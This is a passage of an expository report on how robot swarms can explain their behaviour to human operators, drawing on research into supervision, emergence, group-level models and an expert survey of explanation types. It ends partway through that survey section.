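# Explaining robot swarms to their operators: kinds of explanation and what operators need to understand

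## Robot swarms, their operators and what an explanation is

A robot swarm is a group of robots that carries out a joint task without a central controller. Each robot responds to its own sensor readings and to messages from nearby robots, and the group's behaviour arises from these local interactions. Researchers call this behaviour emergent because no single robot's program contains it. Swarms may consist of aircraft, ground vehicles or underwater vehicles, and their proposed uses include surveillance, delivery, firefighting and search and rescue.

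Most plans for using swarms in the real world still include an operator, a person who monitors the swarm and can give it tasks, correct it or stop it. In *Industry Led Use-Case Development for Human-Swarm Operations*, Clark, Naiseh and colleagues (2022) give two practical reasons for this: parts of a task may be beyond the swarm's abilities, and robots fail. In fields such as healthcare and defence, legal and ethical concerns also require human supervision. An operator who must decide whether to step in needs to know why the swarm is behaving as it is, and research on explaining swarms aims to provide that knowledge.

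### Swarms and centrally planned teams

In a centrally planned team of robots, one computer, the planner, gathers data from every robot, makes the decisions and sends out commands. If one drone in a team of ten fails, the planner calculates new routes and sends them to the other nine. In a swarm, the failed drone's neighbours stop receiving its messages, and each adjusts its flight by its own rule. The gap may close without any machine drawing up a new plan. An engineer can look in the planner's records to find out why a centrally planned team changed course, but to find out why a swarm did so, the engineer has to piece together what many drones sensed and sent.

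Some definitions of "swarm" are looser. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026), in *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, count any three or more unmanned vehicles under a unified command as a swarm, and they recommend central control for missions where failure would be severe. They also describe hybrids in which a central computer makes the mission-level decisions and the vehicles handle low-level behaviour themselves. Haider and Schmidt (2022), in *Defining the Swarm*, reported that NATO had no official definition and proposed one based on outward appearance: a formation of multiple entities that display coordinated behaviour towards an objective. They chose appearance because an outside observer cannot tell whether collective intelligence or some other means of control coordinates the group. This makes sense for people defending against drones, but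 it suits operators less well because two groups that look alike from the ground can fail for different reasons.

Researchers who study explanation use "swarm" in the narrower sense. *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)* (Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn, 2023) excludes multi-robot systems that have explicit goals and whose members execute individual and group plans.

### Where swarms are in use or on trial

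In *Drone Swarms* (2026), a Militarnyi analysis, Artem Veselov judges whether drones form a swarm by whether they exchange information, redistribute targets after losses and change their behaviour as a group. This is a better test than size alone, although news reports often call any large number of drones a swarm. Russia's raids with hundreds of Shahed attack drones fail the test because the drones generally follow assigned routes and there is no public evidence that they reorganise an attack in flight. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, which sent 117 small drones against Russian air bases in June 2025, also fails because its coordination came from eighteen months of human planning. In a civilian example, *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (Mejias and Roberts, 2026) describes a "thousand-strong swarm" at a Sydney light festival, from which almost 90 drones fell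 into the harbour, but a thousand drones can fly in formation without exchanging information.

The clearest combat example in Militarnyi is Ukraine's use of Styx, a system from the company Swarmer. The operator defines the mission and target area, and the drones can then divide reconnaissance and strike roles among themselves, adjust their routes and respond to losses without a separate human command for every decision. Veselov speaks of coordinating three, eight or even twenty-five drones, and concludes that neither side has yet reached autonomous swarm warfare at scale.

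Other systems let one person handle several drones but are not swarms in the strict sense. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes a system in which the operator marks an area on a map and the software calculates collision-free routes for the entire group. The operator can switch between drones with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes. According to the ministry, one battalion doubled its cargo deliveries within a month of adopting the technology. Such systems are partly a response to a shortage of personnel. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian unit called Lasar's Group assigns a raid by five bomber drones to a single pilot.

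The United States is starting from a lower ratio. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in January that each drone needs at least one trained operator, who directs it by remote control during all but the most basic tasks. That month the Pentagon opened a contest, with a $100 million prize, for software that would turn a commander's spoken, written or touch instructions into commands for many vehicles (Defense Innovation Unit, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). In November the department announced that it had advanced the programme, which aims to let one operator direct a mixed fleet. Among other things, the evaluators looked at whether operators could "task, manage and understand" the vehicles (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026).

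European work is mostly at the trial stage. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a demonstration video in which 10 quadcopters relay footage from above a forest to operators on the ground. The French company Thales has begun flight trials of SwarmMaster, a system meant to let drones work together under a single operator, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*. *Innovation From Above* (2026), from Germany's Fraunhofer, lists construction monitoring, wind-farm inspection and the search for disaster survivors as civilian uses. It adds that groups of drones are still generally controlled centrally over mobile networks, and that one Fraunhofer institute is developing a decentralised alternative.

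According to these reports, one person controls one drone in ordinary American practice, five in the Ukrainian bomber unit and perhaps twenty-five in the largest Ukrainian swarms. These figures count only the person at the controls and leave out whoever charges, repairs and recovers the robots. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account of five large field experiments with a military swarm, lists five human roles: a commander, an operator who turned the mission plan into swarm tactics, a "swarm health engineer", a field operations officer and field support staff. Some of these people were needed because of the experiments' short battery life and safety requirements, so a mature system might need fewer.

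### The hurricane case

Clark and colleagues wanted a realistic task for testing ways for people and swarms to work together. They brought 11 professionals from defence and maritime organisations into an online workshop, had three groups each write a scenario, and merged the three into one. In the merged scenario, a hurricane has hit a settlement. Most residents have escaped, but some are trapped in debris and fallen structures. A swarm of drones has to find the survivors, assess their condition and advise on where to send unmanned ground vehicles to evacuate them.

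An operator and an analyst divide the work. During planning, the operator assigns the swarm to blocks of airspace and gives groups of drones their tasks, perhaps starting with schools and housing blocks, where people are more likely to be. During the search, the operator watches positions, batteries and radio links while the analyst checks the incoming images and ranks casualties by urgency. In the response stage, the analyst chooses where to send rescuers or ground vehicles.

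*Demonstrating Performance Benefits of Human-Swarm Teaming* (2023) gives a concrete example of checking results, using a simulator of a similar search. By default, five drones divide twelve possible casualties among themselves using an algorithm called max-sum. As a drone approaches a target, its camera image grows sharper, and the user can mark the target "Casualty" or "No Casualty" before the drone arrives. Marking "No Casualty" early can save a wasted journey, but a mistake could leave a survivor behind.

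The rest of the operator's job is handling failures. The operator can recall drones to base when their batteries run low, and move the drones closer together when radio links weaken. If communication still fails, the drones follow instructions the operator set in advance, such as to carry out the last order and then patrol the area until contact returns.

Naiseh and colleagues added two incidents to this case when they surveyed swarm experts. In one, the swarm suddenly stops on the way to its destination, and in the other, it searches the area but fails to identify all the casualties. The stop is visible on a map, though the map may not show its cause. The drones could be recharging as planned, avoiding an obstacle or waiting for slower members of the group. The operator should probably leave the swarm alone if the stop is part of the plan, but if it is a fault, waiting uses up time that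 trapped people may not have. The missed casualties are harder to deal with because a person whom no drone has detected does not appear on the screen. The operator may have no reason to ask a question unless something else, such as a report from the ground, suggests that the count is wrong.

### Forms of supervision

How much an operator can do about either incident depends on when they can act. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two roles that people often confuse. A human "in the loop" must contribute before the process can produce a decision, while a human "on the loop" can stop or change a process that otherwise runs by itself. In the hurricane case, the analyst is in the loop for the evacuation, since the ground vehicles wait for a location. The operator is mostly on the loop for the search, which continues unless they intervene.

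Baum and Laux then divide supervision from "on the loop" by its timing:

- Constant supervision, which they call synchronous, means that a person watches in real time and can intervene immediately. The operator who follows the drones on a map and recalls one with a weak battery is doing this.
- Periodic review, or asynchronous supervision, means that a person examines logs or completed work at intervals, so corrections affect only later behaviour. A team might go through the records of the hurricane search a day later and change how the drones divide up the next area.
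- Setting limits beforehand, or anticipatory supervision, means that a person fixes constraints before the system acts and can revise them later. The blocks of airspace and the instructions for lost contact are limits of this kind.

The same person may use all of these on one mission, and each calls for a different explanation. A person watching live needs a short answer about what is happening now. A reviewer has time for a longer account of what went wrong, and someone who sets limits needs to know how the swarm, following its rules, will respond to them.

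Sources differ somewhat on whether constant supervision of a swarm is realistic. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich argue that it does not suit decentralised control, because operators struggle to understand and influence the emergent behaviour of many robots in real time. They think periodic review and advance limits remain possible. However, their comparison of control designs relies on qualitative ratings drawn from earlier literature, not on an experiment with operators. Practitioners in Clark and colleagues' workshop designed a job in which an operator does supervise a swarm live, mostly by adjusting settings for groups of drones, such as density or assigned airspace, and seldom by steering a single drone. The two positions are closer than they look if "intervening" means adjusting the group. Part of the remaining disagreement is over whether good explanations can make live group behaviour understandable.

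Constant supervision is also hard on operators. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich point out that people find it hard to stay alert while passively monitoring a highly autonomous system, and that performance can suffer when workload, the mental effort a task demands, suddenly rises. An operator whose swarm flies uneventfully for an hour and then stops without warning faces both problems.

### What counts as an explanation

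An explanation answers a question about why the swarm did or did not do something. Much of the research on explaining AI systems starts from Tim Miller's 2019 survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, which collected what philosophers and social scientists had learned about how people explain things to each other. Three of its points are directly relevant to swarms.

People usually ask for an explanation when something surprises them. An operator has little reason to ask why drones fly straight to the search area, but will ask why they stop halfway. Naiseh and colleagues build on this by treating an explanation as an answer to an unexpected event or a system failure.

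People's questions are also contrastive, meaning they have the form "why this and not that?", even when the speaker leaves out the second half. The right answer depends on that second half. Suppose the drones have landed on a school roof to recharge. If the operator means "why did they stop instead of flying on?", the answer is that their batteries were low. If the operator means "why did they stop there instead of at the base?", the answer is that the base was out of range. Both answers are true, but a system that always gives the first will sometimes fail to answer the operator's question.

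Finally, explanations are selective. People pick out one or two causes that matter for the question. A full causal history of the stop would include every battery reading and every message between the drones, which nobody wants to read in the middle of a rescue. With a swarm, somebody has to decide which of many robots' readings to leave out, and a poor choice could hide the cause the operator needed. Miller's account describes how people explain things in ordinary life, so it is a reasonable starting point for design, but only experiments can establish what an operator can use under time pressure.

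Explanations also differ in scope. A single-decision explanation, which researchers call local, gives the reason for one event: "The swarm stopped because four drones needed to recharge." A whole-system explanation, which they call global, describes how the system works in general: "When a drone's battery falls below the limit, its group waits while it recharges." The first helps an operator who is looking at a stationary swarm. The second is more useful in training or while setting limits, and an operator who remembers it may not be surprised when the swarm stops. Neither can replace the other. For example, an operator who knows the recharging rule can't tell from the rule alone whether recharging or a broken radio caused this stop.

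### What the operator needs to be aware of

Human-factors researchers describe the knowledge that an operator needs as situation awareness. In the standard account, from the engineer Mica Endsley, it has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. (Transparency is a related term that authors define in different ways.)

When the swarm stops on its way, an operator at the first level sees that the drones have stopped and that several batteries are low. At the second level, the operator understands that the stop is a planned recharge, not a fault. At the third, the operator can judge when the drones will move again and whether they will finish the search before dark.

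The levels also apply to the missed casualties. An analyst may perceive that the map shows no survivors on one street. An analyst who stops at this first level could easily assume that nobody is there. To understand why the map shows no survivors, the analyst needs to know whether the drones searched the street properly or lost contact before they could send their images. If they lost contact, the analyst can project that any people there will remain unfound unless someone sends the drones back.

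A display of positions and battery levels mainly serves perception. An explanation of a single decision adds understanding, and knowledge of the swarm's general rules helps with projection. More of each does not always help. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich warn that situation awareness can suffer when an operator must keep switching between the overall picture and individual vehicles. Explaining a group's behaviour in a swarm may require such switching, because the cause may lie with a few of its members.

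## Why group behaviour is hard to explain from the robots' rules

An operator's map shows where a swarm's robots are and how they are moving. To explain the movement, the operator or a supporting computer has to recognise what the group is doing and then find out why. Recognising the behaviour is mostly arithmetic, but finding the reason is harder because different rules can produce the same group motion, and one set of rules can produce several motions.

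### From positions to a named behaviour

Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, break recognition down into steps that a computer can follow:

1. The computer collects data, meaning the position of every robot over some period.
2. It turns the data into information, which includes anything it can calculate from the positions, such as speeds and distances.
3. From the information it takes a few information markers, numbers that each summarise the whole group. Average speed is one example, and the group's centre of mass is another.
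4. It compares the markers with limits that define a named behaviour. While the markers stay within the limits, the group is showing that behaviour.

Vega and Nowzari define three behaviours in this way. Milling means circling together. It requires an average speed above zero and a "circliness" of zero. Circliness is the difference between the farthest and nearest robots' distances from the group's centre, divided by the nearest robot's distance. Aggregation means bunching up. Its marker compares the area of the robots' bodies with the area inside a line stretched tightly around the group. Diffusion means even spacing, and its marker depends on how much the distance from each robot to its nearest neighbour varies. A group can show several behaviours at once, and can start or stop showing one at any time.

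### Six robots on a circle

Vega and Nowzari work through an example in which six robots travel counterclockwise around a circle of radius 1 at a speed of 1. Even spacing puts the robots 60 degrees apart, or π/3 radians, so at time t robot number i is at the point (cos(iπ/3 + t), sin(iπ/3 + t)). (The formula printed in their paper has iπ/6, which would crowd all six into one half of the circle, although their text describes even spacing.) The markers are then easy to calculate:

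- Average speed: each robot's velocity is (−sin(iπ/3 + t), cos(iπ/3 + t)), which always has length 1. The average is therefore 1.
- Circliness: opposite robots cancel out, so the centre of mass is at (0, 0). Every robot is at distance 1 from it, and (1 − 1)/1 = 0.
- Spacing: neighbours 60 degrees apart on this circle are 2 sin(π/6) = 1 apart. All six nearest-neighbour distances are equal, so their standard deviation is 0, and so is the diffusion marker.
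- Compactness: the robots form a hexagon with an area of about 2.6. If each robot has a radius of 0.05, their bodies cover about 0.05 of that area, which gives a score of 1 − 0.05/2.6, or about 0.98. Tightly bunched robots would score 0.

The computer would report that the group is milling and diffusing but not aggregating. An operator could easily take "diffusing" to mean that the robots are moving apart, but the marker records only that they are evenly spaced.

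Real robots never trace a perfect circle, so the designer of a working display has to choose how much deviation from zero to allow. In one of Vega and Nowzari's simulations, robots starting from random positions take about 100 seconds to reach the milling threshold. They follow the same rule throughout, but for most of that time the display would have no label for their behaviour.

### Four causes of the same circle

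None of these calculations uses any information about why the robots move. Vega and Nowzari describe four mechanisms that an observer could not tell apart by watching the circle:

- A rigid object. The six "robots" are parts of one rotating structure, like the ducks on a merry-go-round.
- Fixed paths. The six bodies are separate, but each follows a set course or drifts with a current. A body at the point (x, y) has velocity (−y, x), whatever the other five do.
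- Reactive robots. Each robot drives forward at constant speed and has a sensor with only two readings: another robot is inside a cone in front of it, or none is. The robot turns one way at its maximum rate when it detects another robot, and the other way when it does not. Its program contains no description of a circle.
- A designed formation controller. The designer gives every robot a target to circle. One part of the controller drives the robot around the target, and another part keeps its angular distance from its neighbours.

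The match is idealised for the reactive robots, which steer by constant small corrections. Even so, the answer to "why are they circling?" is different for each mechanism.

The differences matter when something goes wrong, such as one robot breaking down. Robots on fixed paths keep going and leave a gap. Robots with a formation controller may close the gap around the same target, if the designer allowed for a missing member. Reactive robots may settle into a smaller circle or lose the circle. Vega and Nowzari make the same point about robots that imitate animals, noting that systems that look alike in controlled conditions can behave very differently when disturbed.

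An operator therefore cannot learn why a swarm is moving as it is from a display of positions alone. The operator also needs to know the robots' rules, memory and latest sensor readings. Operators have an advantage over an outside observer because they or their engineers know what program the robots run, which would rule out the merry-go-round. But to explain the unexpected stop in the hurricane case, the operator would still need to know which part of the program each drone was carrying out and which reading had triggered it.

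Vega and Nowzari also argue that the process, not the appearance, should decide whether a group is a swarm. Of their four mechanisms, they accept only the reactive robots. They reject the formation controller because its designer built the circle into each robot's instructions. Their standard is strict, and only four of the thirteen published definitions they compare meet all of their conditions. The definition Haider and Schmidt proposed for NATO, which is based on outward appearance, would probably admit all four mechanisms if the observer saw the merry-go-round as six separate objects.

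### One program, three different swarms

Knowing the robots' program is not enough to explain the group's behaviour either. Imran, Abdalwhab and colleagues (2026), in *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics*, ran the same behaviours on three kinds of robots for public performances: tabletop robots 2 cm across, caged flying robots 30 cm across, and human-sized wheeled robots with arms. In one behaviour, Fireworks, the group repeatedly contracts and expands. One cycle took 7.6 seconds on the large wheeled robots, 12.0 seconds on the tabletop robots and 26.9 seconds on the flying robots.

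The researchers traced the difference between the wheeled and flying robots to a counter, which the program uses to switch between contracting and expanding after a certain number of control steps. Both swarms needed about 158 steps for a full cycle, but the wheeled robots carried out 21 steps per second and the flying robots only 5.9. An engineer couldn't tell from reading the program why the flying swarm was slow, because the step rate depended on the machine that ran it.

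The circling behaviour, called Pursuit, varied in size as well. The tabletop robots went around a circle with a radius of about 11 cm in 8 seconds. The larger robots made circles with a radius of roughly a metre and a half, which took the wheeled ones about 58 seconds and the flying ones about 100. All three swarms kept the basic pattern of both behaviours, so the program explains why the robots circle, but not how wide or how fast.

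### Nominal, weak and strong emergence

Researchers often say that a swarm's behaviour is hard to explain because it is emergent. The word has several meanings, and behaviour can be emergent in some of these senses without being hard to explain. The philosopher Mark Bedau distinguishes three kinds of emergence, and Vega and Nowzari adapt his scheme to robots.

Nominal emergence is the broadest notion of emergence. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau calls a property nominally emergent if a whole can have it but its individual parts cannot. For example, six points can together form a circle, which no single point can do. Anyone who knows that the points are all the same distance from a centre can work out that they form a circle. Vega and Nowzari use the term for group patterns that arise without any feedback between the members. Their example is a charity race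 in Chicago, where more than 75,000 rubber ducks drift down a river and look like a flock because the same water carries them all.

In weak emergence, as Vega and Nowzari define it, each member's movement depends on what other members do. Flocks of starlings and the reactive robots on the circle are examples. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) gives a more demanding definition. A state of the whole system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions, including the starting state, but only by simulating every part's changes step by step until that state appears.

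A whole would be strongly emergent if it had causal powers that no account of its parts could explain, even in principle. Consciousness is the usual proposed example. Bedau finds no evidence that strong emergence plays any role in contemporary science, and explaining a robot swarm does not require it, because programs, sensor readings and physical conditions account for every movement.

The same swarm can be weakly emergent under one of the two definitions but not the other. Robots that respond to each other automatically satisfy Vega and Nowzari's definition, but they satisfy Bedau's only if there is no quicker way to work out what the group will do than simulating it. Vega and Nowzari also think the classification depends on what an observer sees and knows, so two people watching the same swarm may classify it differently. They report that engineers tend to call a drone light show a swarm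 because the drones succeed in forming a picture, while biologists and psychologists tend not to because of how the drones form it. For Bedau, the classification depends on whether a short derivation exists, even if nobody has discovered it. If none exists, even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to simulate the swarm.

### The argument from simulation

Bedau's definition suggests an argument that some group behaviour has no short explanation in terms of the robots' rules:

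1. To explain a group behaviour briefly from the rules, someone must be able to derive it from the rules and the starting conditions in a few steps.
2. If the behaviour is weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, the only derivation is a simulation.
3. A simulation has to go through every step of the history, so it gets longer as the history does.
4. Therefore weakly emergent behaviour has no short explanation from the rules.

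Bedau's main illustration is the Game of Life, which has simple rules whose consequences are hard to foresee. It is played on a grid of cells that are either "alive" or "dead". At each step, a living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. One starting pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, grows wildly and scatters smaller patterns across the grid. When Bedau wrote, the only known way to find out whether it would grow forever was to run the game, and it settles down after 1,103 steps. Mathematicians have also proved that no method can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will settle.

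A simulation is a poor explanation for a person. Bedau concedes that derivations by simulation can contain too much accidental detail for anyone to survey. If 100 drones on a search each update their movement ten times a second, a complete derivation of their positions after 20 minutes would be accurate, but it would contain 1.2 million updates, too many for any operator to use.

The argument is valid, but its second premise does not hold for every swarm. *Indirect Swarm Control* (2023), from the same group as Vega and Nowzari's paper, uses school geometry to derive the size of the reactive robots' circle. This circle seems a good candidate for weak emergence, since nothing in the robots' rule mentions it. The derivation places N robots at the corners of a regular polygon, each heading along the circle that passes through the corners. The next robot is then at an angle of π/N from straight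 ahead, at the edge of a field of view 2π/N wide. If the next robot comes into view, the robot behind turns until it loses sight of it, then turns back until it reappears. On average, these small turns carry the robot around the circle. If each robot can detect others up to a distance γ, the circle's radius is γ/(2 sin(π/N)).

For six robots, sin(π/6) is one half, so the radius equals the detection distance. Robots that can detect each other up to one metre away will form a circle with a one-metre radius. A good short explanation for the operator is that the robots circle because each one keeps the robot ahead at the edge of its view.

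The geometry also helps explain the breakdown. The derivation guarantees a stable circle only when the field of view is exactly 2π/N, which is 60 degrees for six robots. With five left, it would have to be 72 degrees, so robots built for six no longer have the guarantee. The guarantee also requires that a robot's own turning circle be no larger than the group's. Otherwise the robots may follow their own circles and never form a polygon.

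This derivation doesn't explain how the robots get into a circle. *Simulate Less, Expect More* (2023) reports that a similar rule produced milling only in certain cases. The researchers ran many simulations with different speeds, turning rates and numbers of robots. A circle was most likely with nine robots that started facing away from the centre, drove at 0.15 metres per second and turned at 0.75 radians per second. In other cases the robots still went around a common centre but kept colliding. So an engineer can derive the size of a stable circle, but may have to run simulations to find out whether a particular group will form one.

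Bedau allows for this by treating weak emergence as a matter of degree. Some behaviour has a shorter derivation in principle, but in practice people have to simulate it. Other philosophers doubt that there is a sharp line. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* recounts Wilson's objection that weak emergence describes only the state of our knowledge, and Epstein's complaint that the idea tries to preserve a "mystery gap" between the parts and the whole. The dispute makes no difference during a mission, because an operator can't use a derivation that nobody has found. It matters more to researchers, because if the obstacle is only a lack of knowledge, somebody may remove it, as happened with the radius of the circle.

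### Explanations at the level of the group

Even where the argument from simulation succeeds, it rules out only short explanations from the robots' rules. Bedau himself argues that explanations at the level of the whole can stand on their own. Suppose a transit strike causes a traffic jam and everyone in an office arrives late. In principle, someone could explain this by tracing the movements of every car, but that would obscure the important fact that the strike pushed traffic above a critical density. Explaining the lateness by traffic density is shorter, and it also shows that people would have been late even if different cars had been on the road.

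People usually discover such regularities by watching many cases. Bedau describes a variant of the Game of Life in which a living cell survives only if exactly three neighbours are alive. Every starting pattern soon collapses into a few small, stable shapes. People can rely on this without deriving it from the rule, although they still need a simulation to find out which shapes will remain. Similarly, an operator can know from repeated observation that a certain swarm always splits when it meets a tall building.

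Not every pattern has an explanation of this kind. In the Game of Life, a "glider" is a small pattern that travels across the grid, and a "glider gun" is a larger one that sends out gliders at regular intervals. If six gliders come from a gun, the gun explains them, and an observer can expect more. But a messy region of the grid could also happen to send out six gliders in a row, and then the only explanation is the history of the individual cells. A gap in a swarm's search pattern could also have either kind of explanation. If the drones always leave gaps near tall buildings, one sentence explains the gap. If two drones happened to turn just when a message was lost, only the records of those drones will explain it. Engineers can often tell the two cases apart by rerunning the simulation with small changes and checking whether the gap returns.

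Information markers are one way to describe a swarm's behaviour briefly. An operator who reads that the average distance between drones has doubled in a minute learns something useful without looking at any single drone. But markers cover only what their designers thought to measure. Imran and colleagues applied two standard markers, polarisation and milling order, to their swarms. Polarisation measures how closely the robots' headings agree, and milling order measures how much the group rotates around its centre. For the six robots on the unit circle, polarisation is 0 and milling order is 1. Neither marker distinguished Fireworks from randomised motion, although the group was plainly contracting and expanding. A third marker, which compares movement towards or away from the centre with movement around it, detected the pattern in eight of nine recordings.

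Robots in a small group can also appear aligned by chance. With four to six robots, random headings produce a polarisation of about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a display that described such a group as "partly aligned" could be reporting noise.

Averaged equations offer a fuller account, because they describe how the group changes and can say why. In *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat a swarm somewhat like a fluid. They write ρ for the density of robots that are in one phase of a task, such as searching, and describe its change over time as

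∂ρ/∂t = −∇·(uρ) + ∇·(D∇ρ) + R

The first term, advection, describes robots moving along a velocity field u, for instance towards a target or away from an obstacle. The second, diffusion, describes them spreading from crowded places to emptier ones at a rate that depends on D. The third, reaction, adds the robots that switch into this phase and subtracts those that leave it. Suppose an operator asks why fewer drones are searching over a school than a minute ago. The drones may have moved on to the next street (advection), spread out because the area was crowded (diffusion), or switched to another role, such as relaying messages (reaction).

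The equation also has a direct link to the motion of single robots. Where the density is above zero, a robot's velocity is v = u − (D/ρ)∇ρ. In other words, the robot follows the velocity field, with a correction that pushes it away from crowding. (Similar averaged equations can describe how opinions spread through a swarm that is choosing between options.)

Jin and colleagues tested their system on foraging, changing formation, and search and rescue, both in simulation and on small wheeled robots. Their equation has limits as an explanation of other swarms. It fits their swarm partly because they penalised the controller during training when the robots departed from the equation. (Why the trained controller picks particular values for u, D and R is a separate question.) Density is also an average over many robots, so it works well for a hundred drones but is of little use for a team of five,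 and it will not identify the one drone with a broken sensor.

### What people infer from watching a swarm

People also form their own explanations from the motion they see. In *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm*, Miyauchi, Groß and Chen (2026) tested how a swarm's behaviour affects people's impressions of it. Ten simulated robots searched a square arena for a hidden target area. After finding it, a robot kept wandering for a fixed time while broadcasting the location to nearby robots, then headed for the target. The researchers varied the robots' speed, spacing and broadcast time, creating 125 versions of the swarm. Ninety people each watched 15 versions online and rated on seven-point scales how friendly and capable the robots seemed.

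Longer broadcasts made the swarm seem warmer, and wider spacing made it seem more competent, but both effects were modest. By the researchers' model, the warmth rating rose by about 0.7 points between no broadcast and the longest one, 16 seconds, and the competence rating rose by about 0.6 points between the closest spacing and the widest. Speed had no detectable effect on either impression.

Many observers commented that robots which stayed to share the location were helping the others, or putting the group before themselves. A timer determined how long each robot broadcast, and the robot would continue for the full time even if no other robot was in range. The observers correctly saw that the behaviour helped the group but mistook its cause. An operator who made the same mistake might expect the robots to help in situations where the timer would make no difference.

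Impressions also predicted which swarms people wanted as teammates. On a common scale, perceived competence had a weight of 0.92 and perceived warmth 0.74, compared with 0.12 for how quickly the swarm finished. This comparison probably overstates the difference, because each person rated competence, warmth and desirability as a teammate after watching the same swarm. A good general impression could have raised all three ratings together, but it could not have affected the finishing time, which came from the simulator.

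In a second study, 16 people each steered one of the robots while the other nine ran on their own. The swarms that observers had rated as warm or competent were mostly rated that way again. However, ratings fell for the swarms that had scored high on both qualities and rose for those that had scored low on both. Miyauchi and colleagues attribute the shift to taking part. Some of it may have occurred because groups chosen for unusually high or low ratings tend to score closer to the average the next time.

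Imran and colleagues studied audiences at performances of their three swarms. They use the term "perceptual gap" for the difference between how a swarm is organised and how an observer thinks it is organised. Across three shows, 54 people filled in questionnaires. Respondents found it easier to see meaning in the movements of the tabletop robots than in those of the other two swarms, and found the tabletop robots more sympathetic and less hostile. They compared the tabletop robots to ants, cells and schools of fish, and wrote about cooperation and shared goals. The flying robots reminded people of birds and jellyfish, but some found them threatening. The human-sized robots seemed like dancers or swans to some viewers and like aggressive machines to others.

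The three swarms shared their basic behaviours, so a viewer's account of what a swarm was "trying" to do depended heavily on things other than the rules. The robots differed in size, sound, costume and staging as well as in how they moved, and the study can't separate the effects of these differences. Imran and colleagues conclude that seeing meaning in a swarm's motion is not the same as liking it. The written answers about the human-sized robots support this, since people read clear intentions into these robots and found some of those intentions threatening. The ratings are weaker evidence, because the tabletop robots scored best on both meaning and sympathy. The questionnaire did not test whether people had correctly identified a task, so it doesn't show how wide the perceptual gap was.

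*Towards Understanding the Impact of Swarm Motion on Human Trust* (2025), a study from Bristol, describes 20 trials in which inexperienced users dealt with a swarm that ran an automated cloakroom. The robots moved either in a structured, grid-like pattern or in an organic, adaptive one. The researchers kept performance the same in both conditions and measured trust with questionnaires and eye tracking. They concluded that performance and reliability were the main drivers of trust, while the style of motion affected how predictable the swarm seemed.

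This looks like the opposite of Miyauchi and colleagues' result, in which impressions counted for more than performance. But the two studies measured different things, and someone may prefer a friendly-looking team in a simulation yet still judge a cloakroom by whether it returns their coat. With only 20 trials, the Bristol study could also have missed a modest effect of motion on trust. Because performance did not differ between its conditions, comparing them cannot show that performance drives trust. That conclusion must rest on other evidence, such as what the users reported.

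The result about predictability may be the more useful one for operators. A grid-like pattern and an organic one can do the same job equally well but give people different expectations of what the swarm will do next. However, people who find a swarm predictable may still be unable to say correctly where the robots will go.

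## Six kinds of explanation named by swarm experts

Observers who don't know a swarm's rules can only guess why it moves as it does. People who build swarms should be better at guessing what has gone wrong and knowing what to ask, so Naiseh and colleagues surveyed them to find out which questions a swarm should be able to answer and what its answers might look like. Researchers had already listed such questions and answers for machine-learning systems and robot motion planning, but nobody knew whether explanations from those fields would help people who work with swarms. The survey produced the xSwarm taxonomy, which has six categories of explanation.

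### How the survey worked

The researchers recruited people through the mailing lists of the Alan Turing Institute's interest group on multi-agent systems and the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub, a British research programme. Thirty-two people opened the online questionnaire. The researchers excluded four who had worked in swarm robotics for less than a year and two who did not finish, which left 26.

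Twelve of the 26 experts were researchers, six were PhD students, two were lecturers and six worked in industry. Sixteen had one to five years of experience with swarms, six had five to ten years, and four had more than ten.

Naiseh and colleagues chose a questionnaire over interviews because they wanted answers from many experts in a short time. They tried out a draft on experts inside and outside their own group. Respondents first read some background on explainable AI, which was meant to stop them from relying on whichever example came to mind most easily. The questionnaire then had four parts:

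1. Experience. Respondents gave their role, their field and their years of work with swarms.
2. Failures in general. They named the main reasons why swarms fail and the kinds of behaviour that would worry them.
3. The hurricane case. They chose when the swarm should explain itself to its operators, and what it should explain. They then read about the sudden stop and the missed casualties. They suggested why each incident had happened and wrote down the questions they would ask to find the fault.
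4. Challenges. They described the difficulties they had met in getting explanations from swarms, and what would help developers.

The incidents were fictional, and the respondents had no flight records to examine. The "explanations" in this survey are therefore experts' guesses at likely causes, rather than explanations generated by a swarm.

The researchers used content analysis, a method in which someone reads free-text answers, sorts the statements into categories and counts them. One of the three researchers sorted the statements. The whole team met several times to check the categories against the answers, and they split, changed, removed and added categories until the categories covered every answer.

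### The categories and their counts

The table gives one explanation and one question from each category, lightly edited. The last two columns show how often each category appeared among the experts' explanations and among their questions.

| Category | Sample explanation | Sample question | Explanations | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | The robots could not agree on some features of the casualty. | What percentage of the robots agree? | 24 | 18 |
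| Path planning | The swarm is trying to avoid obstacles. | Is the route free of collisions? | 22 | 14 |
| Communication | Communication between the robots is limited. | Are the robots synchronised with each other? | 19 | 6 |
| Scheduling | Another group of robots should detect this casualty. | Why does this group have this task? | 14 | 8 |
| Hardware | The casualty is outside the sensors' range. | What are the limits of the sensors? | 16 | 5 |
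| Architecture and design | The swarm has not had enough training in this environment. | How did the developers choose the swarm's size? | 5 | 6 |
| Total | | | 100 | 57 |

Consensus covers what the robots agree on, and path planning covers where they are going and by which route. Communication covers whether messages get through, scheduling covers which robots have which task, and hardware covers physical equipment such as sensors. Architecture and design covers choices the developers made before the mission.

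A single missed casualty could have a cause in any of the six categories, and each cause would call for a different response:

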